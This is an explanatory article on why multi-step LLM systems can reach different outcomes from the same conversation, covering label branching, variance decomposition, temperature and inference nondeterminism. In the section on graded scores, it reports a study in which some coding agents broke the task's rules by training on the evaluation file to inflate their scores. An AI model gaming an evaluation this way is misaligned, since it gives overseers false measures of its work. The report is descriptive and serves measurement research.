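# Bistability in multi-node LLM systems: how the classification of one turn can change the outcome of a conversation

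## What a multi-node LLM system is and what bistability means

A multi-node LLM system is software that produces its replies through several linked steps, at least one of which calls a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given the same conversation twice, such a system can reach two quite different outcomes, such as a refund in one run and fruitless troubleshooting in the other. One name for this behaviour is "bistability", a term from physics that fits some cases much better than others.

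Even a single chatbot playing a parlour game shows the basic effect. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a classroom version of "20 Questions" in which the player has ten questions to find out which object the model is "thinking of". The model's instructions don't specify an object. In the reported game, played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player established that the object was man-made, then asked "Is it relatively small?" and got a Yes. The player later guessed a lamp, which fitted all the answers.

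The application then let the player return to the second question and ask it again with the same earlier history. In sixteen tries, the model answered Yes fourteen times and No twice. It also gave a short reason each time, saying that the object was compact enough to carry when it answered Yes and typically too large when it answered No. The player kept a No and continued. This time the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels, and the guess that fitted was a car. The model alone caused the change in the answer about "relatively small", but the player's choice of later questions contributed to the difference between lamp and car, since a player is unlikely to ask whether a small household object has four wheels.

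The argument behind the game comes from an earlier paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A human player picks an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot in its plain form picks nothing and only generates answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. The paper adds that a designer could easily fix this by having the system write an object down in a hidden note. In the larger systems described next, a label serves much the same purpose as that note, because later steps build on it.

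### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the text so far, the probability of a particular reply of $m$ tokens is a product:

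$$P(w_{n+1}, \dots, w_{n+m} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(w_{n+k} \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n+k-1})$$

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, including the ones the model has just produced. When the draw gives "No" where it could have given "Yes", all the later factors change, and a continuation that was likely a moment ago may now be very unlikely. (How much chance enters each draw depends on a setting called temperature.)

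The same thing happens from turn to turn. Tufino explains that the model keeps no memory between calls, so the chat application stores the dialogue and sends the relevant part back with each new request. An early answer therefore becomes part of the input for later turns. This doesn't always cause flips, which come from questions that leave room for two answers. "Is it man-made?" gave steadier answers than "Is it small?" Students who played the game often asked why a model that samples its text solves textbook physics problems so consistently. Tufino attributes this to such problems having very few plausible continuations, with nearly all the probability on one of them.

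### Nodes, labels and runs

Commercial assistants often chain several LLM calls, an architecture that *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) calls dominant for production AI applications. Suppose an internet provider runs a small four-step system for customer service. A customer writes, "I paid for the faster plan on Monday and it still isn't working." A classifier reads the message and labels it "billing" or "fault". A planner takes the label and the conversation and lists what to do. A retrieval step fetches documents that match the plan, and a writer composes the reply from those documents.

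Either label is reasonable. Under "billing", the planner checks whether the payment went through, retrieval returns the refund rules, and the reply is an offer to reverse the charge. Under "fault", the planner chooses a line test, retrieval returns the router guide, and the reply is a request to unplug the router and wait.

Each of the four steps is a *node*, a step whose output other steps in the system use. Nilayam and Nayak define a node formally as a function that takes the outputs of the nodes feeding into it and gives a probability distribution over its own possible outputs. This definition covers LLM calls, document searches and hand-written rules; a rule puts all its probability on one output. The *turn classifier* is the node that labels the customer's message, and it may be an LLM, a small trained model or a rule. The *label* is the category it assigns to a turn of the conversation.

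A label's effect depends on how the system uses it. Nilayam and Nayak sort the fields in a node's output into those that code uses to choose a path, those that a later node only reads in its prompt, and those that are logged for engineers. Changing a label that is only logged doesn't affect the conversation. In one of the two commercial systems they studied, an early node labels each turn's type and whether it is small talk. If the turn is labeled small talk, the conversation skips the usual steps. The turn type doesn't select a path in code, but the planner reads it in its prompt, so it can still change what the planner does.

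To study the provider's system, an engineer would fix a starting input and the settings, then have the system work through the conversation many times. A *case* is the fixed starting input, here the customer's first message plus either a script or a second model playing the customer to supply the later turns. A *run* is one complete execution, including every turn and every node's output. The *outcome* is the result by which someone judges the run, here solved or unsolved, and the *grader* is the person, rule or other model that assigns it.

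### Two stable states, a barrier and a memory

In physics, a system is bistable if it has two stable states under the same conditions. A light switch is bistable. The lever springs back if you press it gently and let go, but if you press it past the midpoint, it snaps over and stays there. The midpoint is the barrier between the two states, and the lever's position is a record of the last push strong enough to cross it.

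A short equation has the same features:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h$$

Here $x$ is the position of the system and $h$ is a steady push from outside. With $h = 0$ the system can rest at $-1$, $0$ or $1$. If it is moved from $1$ to $0.7$, its speed is $0.7 - 0.343 = 0.357$, which is positive, so it returns to $1$. The resting point at $0$ is the barrier, because the slightest disturbance sends the system away from it, to one side or the other. If the system starts at $-1$ and $h$ rises slowly, it stays on the low side until $h$ passes about $0.385$ and then jumps to the high side. It jumps back only when $h$ falls below about $-0.385$. Between those two values, the system's position depends on where it has been as well as on $h$. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

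Biologists' standard example of bistability in cells is the virus lambda, which infects bacteria and then either lies dormant or multiplies and kills its host. Bednarz, Halliday and colleagues (2014) noted in *Revisiting Bistability in the Lysis/Lysogeny Circuit of Bacteriophage Lambda* that people had long called this switch bistable without settling whether the term was accurate or a loose metaphor. Finding cells in both states in one population does not prove bistability, since rare large bursts of gene activity can produce the same mix. The killing state also need not be stable, because entering it briefly is enough to kill the cell.

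They tested for hysteresis, meaning that a cell's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions. They built bacteria that carried the virus's control circuit without the rest of the virus, so that the cells survived in both states, and used temperature to push them toward one state or the other. Some cultures started at 30°C, in the dormant state, and others at 40°C, in the active one. The team then compared them at temperatures in between. Their model predicted two stable states in a narrow band, roughly 35.5 to 36.5°C. In the experiment, cells in that band tended to keep the state they had started in, so "bistable" is the right word for lambda.

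Two clusters of results are neither necessary nor sufficient for bistability. In *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance*, Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) simulated a bacterial population and got two clusters from cells that each had only one stable state, because the cells carried different numbers of copies of the relevant gene. They also got a single cluster from bistable cells, because the cells influenced one another through a shared chemical signal.

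### Three readings of the same results table

Suppose the internet provider's engineer runs the faster-plan case twenty times, and twelve runs end with the problem solved and eight don't. This split could have at least three causes.

The grader is the easiest possible cause to check. Perhaps all twenty conversations went much the same way, with a partial credit and a promise to call back, and the grader marked some as solved and others as unsolved. The engineer can test this by grading each stored run several more times. If any run's grade changes, at least some of the split comes from the grader. If no grade changes, random grading is not the cause, though the grader could still be consistently wrong.

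Another possibility is *branching*, in which the label sends a run down one of several paths that need not be stable states. To test for it, the engineer keeps everything up to the classifier's output fixed, sets the label by hand to "billing" in one batch of runs and to "fault" in another, and compares the outcomes. If the outcomes change with the label, the label accounts for the split, but they may well not. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had a committee of five LLM agents discuss health financing for twenty rounds, with random sampling switched off. They nudged the model's internal state at points where two tokens were nearly tied, then let fifteen of the resulting changes play out. All fifteen left a lasting difference in the text, but only three changed the committee's final decision. They had picked these fifteen because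 a change had already occurred, so the count shows that a changed token can alter the decision but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

*Strict bistability* also requires both tracks to withstand small disturbances under the same conditions, so that history determines which one the system is in. To test this, an engineer can wait until a run has settled and then disturb it. In a run that has gone into troubleshooting, the engineer might insert a remark about the payment, or change one later label to "billing", and check whether the conversation returns to the router within a turn or two. A run on the refund track should also recover from a small disturbance, while a stronger one should switch a run to the other track and leave it there. If correcting one label is enough to switch the run permanently, there was hardly any barrier between the tracks, and "branching" is the better description.

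Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, shows why it matters to watch a whole run and not only its ending. Kaplanski fed a small OpenAI model its own output for thirty steps, inserted text partway through, and sorted the endings into clusters of similar text. In the main set-up, which kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, up to about 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from a matching undisturbed run. But two undisturbed runs of the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Only around 16% of runs moved to a new cluster when the text was inserted and were still there at the end. An engineer who looked only at the endings would have mistaken a good deal of ordinary randomness for an effect of the inserted text.

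The strict test is hard to apply to a conversation. A transcript grows with every turn, so the system never returns to exactly the same state, and "state" has to mean something coarser, such as whether the run is on the refund track or the router track. Conversations also end. If a support run closes the ticket after four turns, the outcome is permanent because nothing comes afterwards, as with the cell that lambda has killed. This doesn't show that the state was stable. For many short conversations, the strict reading is probably untestable.

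These readings of bistability can all apply at once. A label can send a run down a path that proves stable, and the grader can also be inconsistent.

### What the literature calls it

Most studies of changing outcomes in LLM systems do not use the word "bistability". Tufino writes of bifurcation and sensitivity to initial conditions, and Nilayam and Nayak of trajectory bifurcation. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes instability in committees of models. Some studies use "attractor", the dynamical term for a pattern that a system settles into, but often for a different question. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use it for the habits that particular models fall into when they debate each other, whatever the topic. Their finding is about the models and does not address how one case can end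 in two ways.

Where "bistability" or something equivalent does appear in its strict sense, the system is a different one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, apply the word to groups of fifty LLM agents choosing between two opinions, and they back it up with a measured hysteresis loop. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, proves a theorem about bistability in dialogue, but the dialogue is between two people. In that model the chance $q$ that a partner tries to repair a misunderstanding follows

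$$q_{t+1} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha q_t - \kappa)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the benefit of mutual repair, $\beta$ is how sharply people respond to that benefit, and $\kappa$ is the strain on the conversation. When $\beta\alpha$ is greater than 4, there is a range of strain in which a high and a low level of repair are both stable. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ it runs from 0.862 to 1.138.

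The closest thing to a proof of bistability in a language model itself comes from Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Jones kept the prompt fixed and repeatedly fed a small model the probability-weighted average of its possible next tokens instead of one sampled token. At one setting, the system is bistable in the strict sense: two repeating loops coexist, one of two steps and one of three, and each attracts nearby states. Jones also states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system.

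None of this covers a pipeline in which a turn classifier chooses the path, and there seems to be no published definition of bistability for such a pipeline. Anyone who uses the word for a system like the internet provider's needs to say which meaning they intend. "Branching" is the safer term until someone has disturbed a settled run and found that it returns to its earlier state.

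## How one label can split repeated runs into two outcomes

Branching has simple arithmetic. If the turn classifier labels a message early in a run, every run that succeeds does so after one label or another. The overall chance of success is therefore an average over the labels, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\,P(\text{success}\mid \ell)$$

Here $P(\ell)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns label $\ell$ to this case, and $P(\text{success}\mid \ell)$ is the probability that a run with that label succeeds. Rewriting the classifier's prompt changes $P(\ell)$, while improving the later steps changes $P(\text{success}\mid \ell)$.

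Suppose the internet provider's classifier has to choose between "complaint" and "question" for a customer's first message. In repeated runs of one case it picks "complaint" with probability 0.6. The planner then goes straight to the customer's account, and 95% of these runs succeed. After "question" the customer gets a help article, and only 10% succeed. Overall:

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61$$

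A dashboard would show an overall success rate of 61%, but once a run has its label, its chance of success is either 95% or 10%.

### How much of the variance the label accounts for

Variance measures how far results spread around their mean. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and write $Y$ for the score and $L$ for the label. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

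$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid L]\big)}_{\text{between labels}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid L)\big]}_{\text{within labels}}$$

The variance between labels depends on how far each label's success rate is from the overall mean of 0.61. The rate is 0.34 above the mean after "complaint" and 0.51 below it after "question", so the variance between labels is $0.6 \times 0.34^2 + 0.4 \times 0.51^2 = 0.1734$. The variance within labels is the randomness that remains once the label is fixed, $0.6 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.0645$. The total variance is 0.2379, and 73% of it is between labels.

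On average, 39 of every 100 runs fail, and 36 of those 39 have the wrong label, "question". The share of failures that come after the wrong label is therefore 92%, not 73%.

With two labels, the between-label variance also equals $q(1-q)(a-b)^2$, where $q$ is the probability of the first label and $a$ and $b$ are the two success rates. The label's share of the total variance therefore falls when one label is rare. If the classifier picked "complaint" 95% of the time and nothing else changed, the label would account for only 41% of the variance, but a customer whose message got the rare label would be just as likely to have a failed conversation as before. An engineer who quotes the share should also quote the two success rates.

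If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the part between labels is zero, however different the conversations look. Similar cases may be common. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted 100 tasks ten times each, and the first search query largely determined the path of a run. Yet agreement among the ten runs at the second step poorly predicted whether their majority answer would be correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, it scored between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect because it compares different tasks, not different paths within one task.

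Wang (2025) applied the same law to benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, grouping results by question instead of by label. The variance between questions reflects how much they differ in difficulty. The variance within a question, which Wang calls prediction variance, comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The provider's engineer is running a single case, so all the variance in the example is prediction variance, and grouping the runs by label splits it into variance between labels and variance within them.

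### What a count of successes cannot reveal

A yes/no score has an awkward property. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, $Y^2 = Y$, and if $p$ is the overall chance of success, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[Y^2] - (E[Y])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a single run's outcome depends only on the overall success rate $p$. With $p = 0.61$, it is 0.2379 whether every run has a 61% chance of success regardless of its label, or 61% of runs get a label that always leads to success and the rest get one that always leads to failure. Over 100 independent runs, both systems would have the same distribution of success counts, with a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of about five. Counting successes over more runs would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but it would not show which system produced them.

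The same obstacle appears in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), where a model rates each item several times and the item's true category is hidden. If an item's ratings always agree, each item provides only one yes/no observation. The data then depend only on the weighted average of the two categories' rates, so no number of ratings can recover the separate rates.

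The result from the previous section, twelve runs solved and eight not, is therefore not evidence of two states. The easiest remedy is to log the label. Logging it for twenty runs is more useful here than doing any number of runs without it. Suppose eleven of the twelve runs labeled as complaints succeeded, but only one of the eight labeled as questions did. If the label were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

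When the classifier acts late in a conversation, a logged label can be correlated with failure without causing it. By the fourth turn, for example, the runs already differ in wording, and an impatient tone might both lead the classifier to choose "complaint" and make the customer harder to satisfy. Setting the label by hand removes this problem because the tone no longer affects which label a run gets. On the first turn of a fixed case, the runs have no earlier differences in wording, but the classifier may also produce other output that later nodes read, such as a written reason for its choice.

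If the labels are missing from the log, an engineer can still detect their effect by freezing a run just after the classifier and generating the rest several times (prefix resampling, covered in a later section). Continuations from the same frozen point share a label. With three continuations per point, the example system would give three matching outcomes about 81% of the time, compared with only 29% if every run had a 61% chance of one outcome regardless of label.

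Three results per point are also the fewest that can determine both success rates and the frequency of the labels. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that a mixture of $m$ hidden groups can be recovered when $2m-1$ observations are known to share a group, and that $2m-2$ are not always enough. Pairs would reveal the variance between labels, but they can't determine all three unknowns. The calculation also assumes that all frozen points with the same label have the same chance of success. If their chances vary by an unknown amount, the model that Zhang and Martinez propose for such variation needs at least five results per point to be reliably recoverable.

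The remaining option is to replace the yes/no score with a graded one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. In 312 runs, the best score within the task's data rules was 0.7695. Five runs broke the rules by training on the evaluation file, and they scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293.

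A pass mark set at the starting program's score of 0.7148 would have hidden the split, because all but one of the 312 runs beat it. The score was not enough on its own either. Five more runs broke a different rule, and their scores, from 0.7116 to 0.8036, overlapped with those of both other groups, so sorting them required inspecting the delivered code.

### A sales negotiation run thirty times

An October 2026 experiment provides both a logged label and a graded measure of loss. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had a team of LLM agents try to sell research services to the "Gatekeeper", a simulated executive at a crypto fund. Three agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each drafted a message and then voted on which one to send, which took six model calls per turn. Nakatsu and Wang ran six configurations five times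 each. In three of the configurations, the Gatekeeper could agree to a meeting straight away.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the Gatekeeper's replies, but a fixed rule made the decisions. The rule searched each message for a phrase about overstretched analysts, such as "backlog", and a phrase about taking on their surplus work, such as "overflow research". If a message contained both, the sellers got the meeting. Otherwise, the Gatekeeper refused twice, demanded that the sellers sign a confidentiality agreement through a dummy link, then refused again, and a stopping rule ended the run.

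The baseline agents had instructions to use ordinary sales tactics. The second configuration added a short set of business rules, which Nakatsu and Wang call a constitution, and a "Director", an extra model call that set the strategy for each turn. The third also had a "Monitor", a model call that reviewed the message before it went out, and an automatic check that the message contained a question. These are the calls used in each run:

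| Configuration | Model calls in each of the five runs | Mean | Meetings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Rules and Director | 28, 28, 28, 28, 7 | 23.8 | 1 |
| Rules, Director and Monitor | 33, 32, 8, 32, 8 | 22.6 | 2 |

With the additions, the mean number of calls stayed close to the baseline's 24 because it averages two very different outcomes. In the second row, where the mean is 23.8, one run won its meeting with the first message and stopped after 7 calls, while the other four went through the whole four-turn loop and used 28. The third row has a similar gap, between 8 calls and 32. Runs that won the meeting used 67 to 71% fewer calls than the baseline, while runs that missed used 17 to 38% more, because the Director and the Monitor added calls on every turn.

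The variance formula applies to these counts too. In the second row, the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (28-7)^2 = 70.56$, all of it between the two paths. In the third row, 99.9% of the variance is between the paths, and the rest comes from one message that had to be rewritten because it lacked a question mark. The design nearly guarantees such high shares, because each turn normally makes a fixed number of calls. Token use could vary more. The four long runs in the second row used between 57,495 and 67,758 tokens and the short one used 14,864, so about 97% of the variance is still between the paths, though this figure is rough because there was only one short run.

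The close match between the means is a coincidence. If a fraction $q$ of runs succeed with the first message, the expected number of calls with the Director is $7q + 28(1-q)$. This equals the baseline's 24 when $q$ is about 0.19, and the observed fraction was one in five. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that fraction is 4% to 62%, so the expected number of calls could be between about 15 and 27. The difference between one meeting and two is no more informative. Nakatsu and Wang take these success rates to show that a first-message win is possible but unreliable.

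### Where the variation came from

The classifier in this experiment was a deterministic phrase rule, so all the randomness came from the text it received. Every run began from the same opening line, but the Director proposed different strategies, the agents wrote different drafts and the vote picked different winners. A pitch that offered "supplemental research" to a team with a "backlog" would pass, while one that offered the same team "additional research help" would fail. A perfectly consistent classifier therefore doesn't prevent a split if the nodes before it can still vary their wording.

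In terms of the formula, the business rules and the Director changed how often the favourable label occurred, and there is no sign that they changed anything after it. None of the baseline's five first messages passed the phrase rule, compared with three of ten in the other two configurations. The rule checked every message, so a run whose first message failed could still have won with a later one, but none did. The stopping rule always ended the loop at the fourth turn, so it is unknown whether the loop would have held for longer. The runs therefore clearly show branching but do not test strict bistability.

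The experiment also had a known solution, because the agents' business rules told them to present the service as "overflow / supplemental research capacity", which includes a phrase the Gatekeeper accepts. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often negotiations with real customers would split like this.

In October, the median number of calls rose from 24 for the baseline to 28 with the Director and 32 with the Monitor. Nakatsu and Wang had run each configuration once in May 2026. In those runs, the baseline took 24 calls, while the version with the Director won in one turn with 7 and the version with the Monitor won in one turn with 8, about 70% fewer than the baseline.

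The May prompts are part of the explanation, because they favored the Director over the baseline agents. The Director had to use the phrases "analyst backlog" and "overflow research", which satisfied the Gatekeeper's rule, while the baseline agents were told not to use that approach. A different model also wrote the Gatekeeper's replies in May, and according to the paper, the study's design can't separate the effects of the two changes. But that model can't have affected a win on the first message, because it had not yet written anything. Luck is another possible explanation. At October's combined rate of three in ten, two single runs would both win immediately about 9% of the time.

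In the other fifteen October runs, the label changed the conversation but not the result. These runs used a second scenario, in which a message with the right phrases drew technical questions instead of a meeting. In the first two turns, nine runs got those questions and six got only refusals. All fifteen then reached the demand that the agents sign the agreement, which their rules forbade.

Five runs were configured to stop there, and they ended without a meeting. In the other ten, the system was configured to erase the agents' copy of the conversation and send a fixed message containing every phrase the Gatekeeper required. All ten got the meeting, although only four had drawn the technical questions. In five of those ten, a model first drafted the message, but an automatic phrase check rejected all five drafts, including four that the LLM reviewer had approved.

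## Why the same turn gets different labels

A language model generates a label by random draw, as it does its other tokens, so the same message can get "complaint" in one run and "question" in the next. The probabilities come from the score the model gives each possible label. How often the label changes depends on the *margin*, which is the difference between the two highest scores, and on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours higher scores.

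### Margin and temperature

Suppose the internet provider's classifier writes its label as a single token, and only two labels have any real chance. If their scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of the first label is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}, \qquad d = z_1 - z_2$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{z_1/T}$. Only the margin $d$ between the scores matters. A low temperature enlarges the margin, making the leading label more likely.

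In the earlier example, the classifier picked "complaint" with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.4 at temperature 1. The table shows how such a case changes as the temperature falls, assuming that the temperature affects only the classifier. The last two columns use the example's success rates of 95% after "complaint" and 10% after "question".

| Temperature | Probability of the leading label | Chance that two runs get different labels | Success rate if "complaint" leads | Success rate if "question" leads |
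|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 48% | 61% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 43% | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 21% | 85% | 20% |

Lowering the temperature makes the label more consistent, but not more accurate. If the wrong label is slightly more probable than the right one, a low temperature makes the system choose the wrong label more often.

A message such as "Please cancel my account" might have a margin of 5. At temperature 1, its leading label has a probability of 0.993, and two runs get different labels only about 1.3% of the time. Ambiguous messages have small margins because the text supports more than one label. In "I paid for the faster plan on Monday and it still isn't working", the payment suggests a billing problem and "still isn't working" suggests a fault. Vague label definitions also make margins small. If the classifier's prompt doesn't specify how to label a paid upgrade that hasn't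 taken effect, the model has little basis for scoring one label well above the other.

The margin also depends on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several models each multiple-choice question ten times, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. When they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of consistent questions fell from 79% to 50% for the small Llama-3-8B-instruct, but only from 98% to 94% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The small model's average accuracy fell much less than its consistency, from 64.5% to 61.6%, so an engineer tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the instability.

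A model can also be consistently wrong. Mixtral-8x7B, another of the tested models, was consistent on 99% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and consistently wrong on 29% of all the questions.

### Reasoning before the label

Many classifiers write a few sentences of reasoning before they commit to a label. The reasoning is itself sampled text, and the label depends on it. If $x$ is the classifier's input and $r$ is a piece of reasoning, the probability of label $\ell$ is an average over everything the model might have written first:

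$$P(\ell \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\ell \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the reasoning focuses on the payment in 60% of runs and on the slow connection in the other 40%. Once the model has written either version, it picks the matching label with probability 0.99. Overall, "billing" still occurs in about 60% of runs, but nearly all the variation in the label now comes from the reasoning. An engineer who logs the probability of the label token will see 0.99 in almost every run and may conclude that the message is clear.

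Lowering the temperature for the label alone would do almost nothing here. Lowering it for the reasoning as well would make the runs more alike, but they might converge on the less common label. At a very low temperature, the model picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting reasoning may not reach the conclusion that most sampled reasoning reaches.

Reasoning can make the label less stable or more stable. If the prompt contains a rule that settles the question, such as "treat a paid upgrade that has not started as billing", a model that reasons first may find and apply the rule in every run. The effect therefore needs to be measured by running the same input repeatedly with and without reasoning.

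### When the input has changed

A label can change because the classifier's input changed, so a changed label doesn't prove that the classifier is inconsistent. The classifier often reads text that other nodes produced, such as a rewrite of the customer's question, a summary of the conversation or retrieved documents, and this text can change between runs. In tests where a second model plays the customer, the customer's words can change too. Changed input also explains why Nakatsu and Wang's phrase rule made different decisions.

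An engineer can separate the two causes by storing the exact text the classifier received in each run, including its instructions. Replaying one stored input many times measures the classifier's own variation. Repeating this with inputs from several runs shows how much the earlier nodes contribute.

Suppose a summary node produces one of two summaries, each half the time. After "Customer paid for an upgrade that has not been applied", the classifier picks "billing" with probability 0.95. After "Customer reports a slow connection since upgrading", it picks "billing" with probability 0.25. Across all runs "billing" has a probability of 0.60, the same as if the classifier had read one fixed text every time and picked "billing" in 60% of runs. But by the law of total variance, 51% of the label's variance comes from the summaries and 49% from the classifier.

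In this example, setting the classifier's temperature to zero would make the system as a whole slightly less consistent. The classifier would always give the same label to the same summary, but it would pick "billing" after the first summary and "fault" after the second, so the labels would split 50 to 50 instead of 60 to 40. It would be better to make the summary more stable or to let the classifier read the customer's own words.

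### How repeatable turn classifiers are

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether models give the same assessments when they receive the same real customer-service calls repeatedly. They used 15 anonymized calls from a contact centre, 52 minutes in total, divided into 552 segments. They gave the audio and a carefully prepared transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model assessed all the material four times at temperature 0.3, on 213 measures such as the customer's emotions, engagement and intentions.

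For each measure, they calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between segments rather than between repeated runs on the same segment. A measure that gave each segment the same score in all four runs would get 1. They called 0.9 or more "excellent" and anything below 0.5 "poor". The table shows how many measures were excellent in a single run, for selected categories and overall.

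| Kind of measure | Number of measures | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Engagement | 46 | 24 | 17 | 44 |
| Emotion and tone | 64 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Personalization | 12 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| All categories | 213 | 88 | 46 | 126 |

Only 31 of the 213 measures (14.6%) were excellent in all three models, while 26 were poor in all three. Averaging the four runs raised the number excellent in all three to 89, but a live system would need four calls per turn to get the same benefit.

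The intention measures, which are the closest to the labels that route a conversation, did fairly well. The emotion measures did badly, which is a bad sign for any system that sends a customer to a human agent when it detects frustration. The newer Gemini model was more repeatable than the older one overall but much less repeatable on personalization, so an engineer who upgrades a classifier's model needs to retest its repeatability.

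These figures don't directly measure how often a label changes. An intraclass correlation can be low just because the segments barely differ. If almost every customer is calm, a few random changes between "calm" and "angry" can outweigh the real differences even though most repeated labels agree. The models were also one or two generations old by late 2026, and some of the variation at temperature 0.3 comes from ordinary sampling.

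Two models can each give repeatable results and still disagree with each other. Krzemińska and colleagues found 31 measures with excellent repeatability in every model, but all three pairs of models showed near-ideal agreement on only nine of them.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should get identical labels, and usually they do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested twenty models on 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and repeated every scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero. The answers hardly varied, but the paper also quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at this setting "results will not be fully deterministic".

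Temperature zero isn't always available either. Some providers have fixed the temperature of their reasoning models, so engineers should check the current documentation for the exact model they're using.

The remaining variation begins with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the exact answer, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

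A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order in which it adds them can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*. The programs that run on the graphics chip split their sums differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest split depends on the size of the batch. A customer's message can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the server.

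Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero. It mostly rules out the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same outputs, but a single user can't control the other requests.

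To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

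The count of 80 different texts overstates the risk for a classifier. A label in the first few tokens of the reply would have been the same in all 1,000 runs, and many of the 80 texts may differ only in wording, as the two versions of the birthplace do. Longer outputs give rounding more opportunities to change a token, so a classifier that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its label is more likely to be affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and even change a benchmark score.

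### Which labels rounding can change

Rounding affects uncertain choices much more than confident ones. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times alongside different sets of other requests, using models from four companies and four kinds of chip. They tracked the probability of each candidate token up to the point where the outputs first differed. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip.

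Rounding changes a probability most when it is near 0.5. Fu and colleagues found that rounding changes the raw scores by similar amounts whether a token is likely or unlikely. Under the temperature formula, at temperature 1, a small change in the margin changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If the margin changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001.

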